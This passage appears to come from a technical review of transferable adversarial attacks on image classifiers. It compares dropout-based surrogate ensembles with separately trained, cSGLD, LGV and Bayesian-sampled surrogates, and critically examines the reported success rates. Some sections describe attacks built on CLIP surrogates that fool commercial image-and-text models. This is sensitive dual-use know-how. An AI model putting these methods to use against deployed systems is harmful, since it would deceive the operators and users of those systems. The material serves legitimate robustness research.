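The attacks with input dropout seem to have run for 50 steps and the others for ten. This probably didn't inflate the gain over plain I-FGSM, which tends to transfer worse with more steps. But in a separate test with the same surrogate, going from ten steps to 50 raised the combined attack's success on ordinary targets by an average of 6.9 points across ten step sizes. The extra steps may account for about half of the 14.3 points that input dropout appears to add to that attack.

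The last row has a similar problem. That attack averages the logits from drop rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so it needs five forward and backward passes per step instead of one.

A fairer experiment used 50 steps at every drop rate, including zero. Rates up to 0.2 improved transfer to ordinary models, with the best results at about 0.1. Rates up to 0.5 improved transfer to adversarially trained models. Models with built-in denoising were easiest to fool at 0.4 or 0.5, but even attacks crafted on four surrogates together fooled them less than 13% of the time.

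The best-controlled figures for dropping pixels are therefore the gains of 11.9 and 6.7 points in Su and colleagues' comparison. Dropping activations produced much larger gains in the same tests. Su and colleagues think masks on pixels may be less able to capture the information a classifier uses to recognise objects.

### Attention heads and patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates from layer to layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and control how much information each token receives from the others. An attack can drop some of these heads at random.

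*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each attention head and sets the head's attention scores to zero if the number is below a threshold, so the threshold is the drop rate. ViT-B/16, one of the surrogates, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a mask has only 144 entries.

Their method for choosing the drop rate could be useful for other dropout attacks. For each of their four surrogates, they search for the rate at which its adversarial examples best fool the other three. The search runs 50 trials on images kept separate from the test images. This tunes the rate for transfer without using the real targets. Neither the accuracy rule from Ghost Networks nor Zhong and Deng's procedure does this. However, the attacker needs several models.

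Besides randomly dropping heads, Cao and colleagues randomly scale the attention scores and mix features in the layers between attention steps. Together, the three changes raised average success from 70.5% to 93.4% on eight vision transformers, and from 48.1% to 78.8% on a group of eight mostly convolutional targets.

The full attack needs six times as much computation as the plain ensemble, which may explain part of this gain. But more computation does not guarantee a better attack, since SMER, a rival ensemble attack, used about three times as much as the full attack and did worse on average.

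Each change also improved transfer on its own. When Cao and colleagues removed one change at a time, transfer fell most without feature mixing. They point out that head dropping and score scaling both alter attention, so either can partly replace the other.

RaPA's weight masks also work well with vision transformers. With ViT as the surrogate, Su and colleagues report an average of 51.2% on ten convolutional targets, compared with 40.1% for clean feature mixup and 17.0% for a self-ensemble attack designed for vision transformers. They did not test head dropping for comparison.

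An attacker can also drop whole patches, which is harsher than dropping the same number of scattered pixels. At a rate of 10%, pixel masks remove about 26 of the 256 pixels in each 16-by-16 patch, leaving most of its content visible. Patch masks at the same rate completely remove about 20 of the 196 patches in a 224-by-224 image, so the adversarial change has to work without depending on any one region. Dropping tokens in later layers should be milder, because by then the remaining tokens have picked up some of the dropped tokens' information. Su and colleagues compared dropping pixels, activations and weights, but not patches or tokens, so where those two would rank is unknown.

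### Changing the drop rate during the attack

Most dropout attacks keep the drop rate fixed. *One Attack to Fool Them All* varies it while crafting images on three CLIP models of different sizes. The attack drops attention weights and the outputs of the feed-forward layers. At each of its 300 steps, it draws a random drop rate between zero and a cap, which moves gradually from one value to another. The table gives average success rates on six commercial models that handle both images and text.

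| Cap for the largest surrogate | Cap for the other two | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | No dropout | 71.2 |
| 0.05 → 0.20 | 0 → 0.15 | 72.7 |
| 0.05 → 0.10 | 0 → 0.05 | 74.0 |
| 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 75.8 |
| 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.05 → 0.10 | 81.4 |

The best schedule raises the cap slowly from a moderate starting value and scores 10.2 points higher than the attack without dropout. The amount of dropout cannot explain its lead, because the schedules that scored 72.7%, 75.8% and 81.4% all have the same average cap. A rising cap alone doesn't explain it either, because the falling schedule scored higher than two of the three rising ones.

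The differences may also be less reliable than they look. The scores on individual models are whole numbers in every row except the last, which suggests those runs used about 100 images. The last row's scores have one decimal place and probably come from the full set of 1,000. With 100 images, an average near 75% over six models has a standard error of roughly two to four points, so the weaker schedules' gains of 1.5 to 4.6 points could be due to chance. The gain of 10.2 points is less likely to be due to chance, but it may come from comparing results on different images. None of the schedules keeps the cap constant, so the test cannot show whether changing the drop rate is better than choosing one good value.

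## How does it compare with attacking separately trained or Bayesian-sampled models?

An attacker can also obtain many surrogates by training several networks separately, saving weights during one training run, or sampling weights around a finished network. These methods have beaten Ghost Networks in almost every direct comparison, but most of them need extra training. The comparisons seem to have used skip scaling rather than dropout, so they are only indirect evidence about dropout.

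### What one trained network leaves out

Training the same architecture twice on the same data gives two different sets of weights, because training starts from random values and goes through the data in random batches. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore treat the target's weights as a random draw from the possible results of training. The attacker would like an image with a high loss on average over those results. A dropout attack maximises a different average:

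$$\text{dropout: } \; \mathbb{E}_r\left[ J(x^*, y; w_0, r) \right] \qquad \text{ideal: } \; \mathbb{E}_w\left[ J(x^*, y; w) \right]$$

Here $w_0$ is the surrogate's one set of trained weights, $r$ is the mask, and $w$ ranges over all the weights that training might have produced. A quirk of $w_0$ that persists under most masks can still affect every step of the attack, however many masks the attacker draws.

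In the Ghost Networks study, making all the copies from one trained network seemed to make little difference, since 30 copies of three trained networks did only slightly better than 30 copies of one. Later studies found larger differences.

### Training the networks separately

If the attacker knows the target's architecture, training data and training method, training new networks in the same way samples exactly from the ideal distribution. With unlimited computation, no other approach should transfer better to that architecture.

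Gubri and colleagues measured how many networks this takes. They attacked ResNet-50 surrogates with 50 steps of I-FGSM, using one network per step, and tested the images on another ResNet-50. With pixel values between 0 and 1, one set of attacks could change each colour value by at most 4/255. The other limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 3, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 2/255. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last row is a method that needs less computation, described below.

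| Surrogates | Training epochs in all | Limit on each value | Limit on total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 130 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Two networks | 260 | 74.3 | 80.4 |
| Five networks | 650 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Fifteen networks | 1,950 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Fifteen samples from one training run | 225 | 90.8 | 94.4 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Every attack in the table computed 50 gradients per image, so the extra success comes from using varied surrogates rather than a longer attack. The first five networks provide most of the benefit.

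Separately trained networks can also have different architectures, which dropout masks cannot provide. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked two small vision transformers and two convolutional networks together, using ten steps of MI-FGSM with $\epsilon = 8$. The resulting images fooled nine unseen transformer-based models 39.3% of the time on average and eight unseen convolutional networks 46.3%.

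Replacing each surrogate with seven checkpoints, copies of its weights saved during training, raised these rates to 50.5% and 55.0%, so variety within each architecture helped even though the ensemble already had four distinct ones. Zou and colleagues got even higher rates, 58.7% and 63.2%, from the original four networks by combining gradients from the image regions each network relies on with gradients from the rest of the image. Their attack computes 32 gradients per step, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

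### Sampling weights during one training run

The fifteen samples in the table above come from cyclical stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, or cSGLD. It replaces several training runs with one long run that repeatedly leaves one solution and looks for another:

1. Start training at a high learning rate, so that the weights move a long way.
2. Lower the learning rate gradually until the weights settle near a good solution.
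3. Near the end of the cycle, add random noise to each update and save the weights after each epoch.
4. Raise the learning rate again and start the next cycle.

The noisy update in the sampling stage has the form

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta_k \nabla U(w_k) + \sqrt{2 \eta_k} \; \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate and $U$ is the training loss summed over the data, plus the penalty on large weights. Each update estimates its gradient from one batch. Without the noise, the weights would settle at a minimum of $U$. With it, they keep moving and visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

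On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues ran five training cycles of 45 epochs and saved three sets of weights per cycle. The attack shuffles the 15 resulting networks and uses one per step, returning to the first after the last. This makes it a longitudinal ensemble, like a dropout attack with one mask per step, and both attacks compute the same number of gradients.

The paper's main result is a 94% success rate with 2.4 exaflops of training (an exaflop here is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), compared with 11.6 exaflops for separately trained networks. The 94% applies when the perturbation's total length is limited and the target has the same architecture as the surrogate.

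The 11.6-exaflop figure also appears in Gubri's 2023 doctoral thesis, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, but it doesn't fit the paper's detailed results. In those results, cSGLD matches the success of 4.91 separately trained networks. At 130 epochs each, those networks need about 638 epochs (about 6.7 exaflops), which is 2.84 times the 225 epochs cSGLD needs. Counting 225 epochs for each network instead gives 11.6 exaflops. The saving is therefore nearly threefold rather than fivefold.

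cSGLD also improved transfer to other architectures. Gubri and colleagues took five ImageNet architectures, attacked four and tested on the fifth. With 135 training epochs for each surrogate architecture, replacing one ordinary network per architecture with cSGLD samples raised the success rate by 13.6 to 29.9 points at the 4/255 limit. On CIFAR-10, where they also tried four separately trained networks per architecture, those networks beat cSGLD on all five targets at the same limit. On VGG-16, for example, they reached 59.8% against 49.2%, but they needed four times as much training.

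Some of the CIFAR-10 results exaggerate the value of varied weights. When the perturbation's total length was limited, cSGLD reached 92.4% on the surrogate's own architecture, while fifteen separately trained networks reached 62.1%. About 59% of the separately trained networks' gradients were almost exactly zero, compared with 3% for cSGLD, so many attacks on those networks had almost no gradient to use. When the change to each value was limited instead, the attack used only the gradient's sign and not its size, and the fifteen networks reached 97.8% and cSGLD 92.7%.

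A closer match to the posterior does not guarantee better transfer either. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the standard reference method for sampling a posterior, but it is too slow for large networks. On a small network for the MNIST digits, images crafted on its samples fooled an ordinary network of the same architecture 1.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for images crafted on one ordinary surrogate and 61.8% for those crafted on cSGLD samples. Most gradients from the Monte Carlo samples were close to zero, but most of the ordinary surrogate's gradients were too.

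### Collecting weights around one solution

LGV, short for large geometric vicinity, starts from a trained network. Gubri and colleagues continue training it for five to ten epochs at a constant high learning rate, half the initial rate of the original training. They save the weights four times per epoch, which gives 20 to 40 networks. Each attack step uses one of these networks, chosen at random. The extra training is about 4% to 8% of the 130 epochs needed to train a ResNet-50 from scratch.

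The high learning rate keeps the weights from converging, so they move around a wide region where the loss stays fairly low. Unlike dropout masks, which are drawn independently of the training data, these movements follow gradients from training batches, so they tend to go in directions that the data constrain little.

The table gives untargeted success rates, in percent, for 50 steps of I-FGSM from ResNet-50 at 4/255. The third row is for attacks on a single network whose weights are the average of all those LGV saved.

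| Networks attacked | Another ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3 | 29.6 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Ghost Networks | 63.9 | 43.8 | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9 | 63.9 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| LGV | 95.4 | 85.5 | 67.8 | 25.3 |
| LGV with Ghost Networks | 94.2 | 83.0 | 66.6 | 24.4 |

LGV beat Ghost Networks by 18.5 to 44.5 points on all eight targets in the study, with the same number of gradients. Variety accounts for only part of this lead, since the averaged network, a single fixed surrogate, also beat Ghost Networks on every target. Moving from the original network to the averaged one gives about four-fifths of LGV's total gain on another ResNet-50, half on VGG-19 and about a third on Inception-v3. Variety seems to matter more when the target is less like the surrogate.

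The direction of the weight changes matters as well as their size. Gubri and colleagues took the differences between LGV's saved weights and their average, halved them, and added them to a separately trained ResNet-50. Attacks on the resulting networks transferred about 10 points better on average than attacks on copies of the same ResNet-50 with random noise added to the weights, which suggests that the useful directions are partly shared between training runs. Dropout removes units at random, so it cannot target these directions.

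### Sampling weights from a normal distribution

The Bayesian attacks of Li, Guo and colleagues work with or without extra training. Without it, each step draws new weights from a normal distribution centred on the trained ones and adds random noise to the image. This version is the closest of these methods to dropout because it needs only one trained network.

The version with extra training fine-tunes the network for ten epochs so that it tolerates these disturbances. Training minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights and images:

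$$\min_{\hat{w}} \; \max_{\Delta w, \, e_1, \ldots, e_n} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i + e_i, \, y_i; \, \hat{w} + \Delta w)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the centre of the distribution, $\Delta w$ is a small change to the weights and $e_i$ is a small change to training image $x_i$. In practice, Li, Guo and colleagues approximate the worst changes with one step along the gradient. This resembles training a network with dropout before attacking it with dropout, except that the disturbances during training are deliberate rather than random. In the strongest version, the path of the weights during fine-tuning also determines how much each weight varies.

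The next table gives average success rates on ten ImageNet models for untargeted attacks crafted on ResNet-50 in 50 steps with $\epsilon = 8$. Five of the targets are convolutional and four are transformers.

| Attack | Extra training | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | No | 20.5 |
| Input diversity | No | 44.5 |
| Normal noise on weights and image | No | 45.1 |
| Same, with the spread of the image noise learned during the attack | No | 56.4 |
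| LGV | Yes | 45.2 |
| Earlier Bayesian attack, weights only | Yes | 56.1 |
| Normal noise on weights and image | Yes | 65.5 |
| Same, with the spread of the weights learned in fine-tuning | Yes | 75.2 |

Without extra training, most of the improvement came from image noise. Adding it to weight noise raised the average by 17 points, so weight noise alone must have averaged about 28%, only about eight points above I-FGSM. Random copies of one network usually add a similar amount.

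Comparisons of fine-tuning objectives also suggest that much of the apparent advantage of Bayesian sampling may come from a slightly more robust surrogate. When fine-tuning ignored changes to both the image and the weights, the attack averaged 47.7%. Training the surrogate to tolerate changes to the image raised this to 74.3%, and the best combination with tolerance for changed weights reached 75.6%. The attack sampled weights in all three cases, but most of the gain came from making the surrogate robust to small changes in its input.

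The rows also differ in computation. The Bayesian attacks on weights and image combine five sets of weights with five noisy images, so they compute 25 gradients per step. Li, Guo and colleagues gave LGV five networks per step.

LGV's success rate varied widely around its average. LGV fooled VGG-19 90.8% of the time but ViT only 14.2%, while the strongest Bayesian attack fooled ViT 58.2% of the time.

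### Direct comparisons with Ghost Networks

LGV's lead over Ghost Networks may partly reflect the extra training that only LGV received. The cSGLD study controlled for this by training both surrogates for 135 epochs. The table gives success rates, in percent, from ResNet-50 with the same 50-step attack at 4/255.

| Networks attacked | Another ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | MNASNet | EfficientNet-B0 |
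|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 47.8 | 32.3 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 12.8 |
| Ghost Networks | 67.0 | 46.7 | 32.6 | 31.1 | 17.7 |
| Input diversity | 76.6 | 62.6 | 50.2 | 49.3 | 32.6 |
| cSGLD | 78.7 | 65.1 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 31.1 |
| cSGLD with Ghost Networks | 87.3 | 76.0 | 71.7 | 61.5 | 37.2 |

cSGLD beat Ghost Networks by 11.7 to 28.9 points, so spending the same training on varied weights was clearly better than making random copies of one network afterwards. The result applies to an attacker who trains from scratch. Someone who downloads a finished network gets Ghost Networks without any training, while cSGLD still needs the whole run.

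The results on CIFAR-10 were closer. With momentum in both attacks, cSGLD beat Ghost Networks by 92.8% to 80.3% on the surrogate's own architecture, a residual network. Ghost Networks were slightly ahead on the VGG models, which are not residual networks, by 34.2% to 32.0% on VGG-16 and 29.4% to 28.5% on VGG-19. Samples from the surrogate's own training distribution help most when the target comes from the same distribution, and that advantage can disappear on a different architecture.

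Ghost Networks raised cSGLD's success by 6.1 to 10.9 points in the ImageNet table, but lowered LGV's by 0.9 to 2.9 points on all eight of its targets. Gubri and colleagues conclude that random changes to a network's internal features are "cheap and bad proxies" for the changes LGV finds in the weights. The number of networks may also explain the difference. The shorter cSGLD run saved only nine networks, so a 50-step attack reused each one five or six times, and using randomly altered copies removed this repetition. LGV had up to 40 networks, so there was much less repetition to remove.

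Both studies attacked residual networks with the original Ghost Networks settings, which implies they used skip scaling. They also predate RaPA, whose random weight masks did much better than skip scaling in Su and colleagues' tests of targeted attacks.

### The 2026 benchmark

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues also covers ensemble attacks. Its untargeted tests use 1,000 ImageNet images, $\epsilon = 16$, and ten steps of size 1.6, usually with momentum. The surrogate is ResNet-50 unless stated otherwise. The 13 models tested are four convolutional networks (including the surrogate), four transformer-based models and five defences.

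The next table gives average success rates in percent. The column for convolutional targets leaves out ResNet-50. MBA is the earlier Bayesian attack by Li, Guo and colleagues, which varies only the weights.

| Attack | All 13 models | Three convolutional | Four transformer-based | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, one network | 38.3 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| Input diversity, one network | 49.6 | 64.8 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
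| Ghost Networks | 43.9 | 66.5 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| LGV | 58.8 | 91.2 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Four separately trained networks | 66.8 | 99.8 (surrogates) | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| MBA | 74.1 | 98.6 | 71.0 | 56.6 |

Ghost Networks rank last among the ensembles. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited variety, but the comparison is less even than it looks.

Ghost Networks seem to have used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, although according to the benchmark every ensemble attack used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 at once. They fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but the other three only 51.6% to 77.4% of the time, whereas the attack on all four fooled each of them at least 99.4% of the time. That would make MI-FGSM on one network the fairer baseline, and Ghost Networks beat it by 16.9 points on the other convolutional networks.

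Ghost Networks' 9.9% success rate against the Swin transformer also looks wrong, because it is lower than the 15.7% for plain I-FGSM, which Ghost Networks beat on almost every other model. Without Swin, Ghost Networks average 46.7%, compared with 39.1% for MI-FGSM. Their low score on transformers in the benchmark may therefore be partly an error, but correcting it would still leave them behind LGV and MBA.

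MBA's result complicates the explanation based on variety. MBA fine-tunes one network and samples around it, yet it beat four separately trained networks of different architectures on the transformer-based models and on the defences. Starting from a single trained network therefore does not by itself prevent an attack from transferring well. Ghost Networks lack MBA's extra training, which can provide both more useful variation and a better network at the centre. The benchmark does not measure variety separately, so it does not show how much each contributes.

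### The case for dropout

Dropout's main advantage is that the attacker needs only one finished network and no training set. LGV and MBA also start from one network, but both then need several epochs of training on a large labelled dataset. That dataset is public for ImageNet but may not be for a face recognition model.

Dropout can also be added to other methods. Combining Ghost Networks with cSGLD produced gains, as did adding them to ensembles of different architectures. The small losses with LGV suggest that random changes can be redundant when the surrogates already vary enough. Masking the averaged LGV network might work better, because adding random noise to its weights raised success on ResNet-152 from 63.9% to 71.7%.

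The benchmark's short runs may exaggerate the gap between dropout and the other methods, but they are less likely to explain the ranking. With one mask per step, ten steps allow only ten masks, whereas the original study got its best results from a hundred, and dropout in face recognition needed far longer runs to improve on a strong baseline. However, LGV also uses one network per step and had the same ten steps. Ghost Networks also trailed LGV and cSGLD in the 50-step ImageNet tests, where they could use 50 different copies.
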